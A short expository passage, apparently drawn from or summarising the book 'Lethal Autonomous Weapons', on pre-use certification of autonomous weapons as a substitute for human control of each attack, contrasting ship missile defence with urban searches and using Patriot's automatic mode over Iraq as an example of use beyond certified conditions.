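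When there is no time for a person to step in, people can still answer for a weapon by certifying it before it is used. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* compares this with human control of each attack, and for now rules out autonomous weapons for attacks with high uncertainty. Certification suits a ship's last defence against missiles better than a search for fighters in a town, because testers can reproduce most of what the ship's weapon will face.

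Whoever signs the certificate has to state the conditions it covers, and commanders have to stay within them. An official could in good conscience have certified Patriot's automatic mode for its original job of stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, but someone else would have had to answer for using it in the crowded airspace over Iraq.
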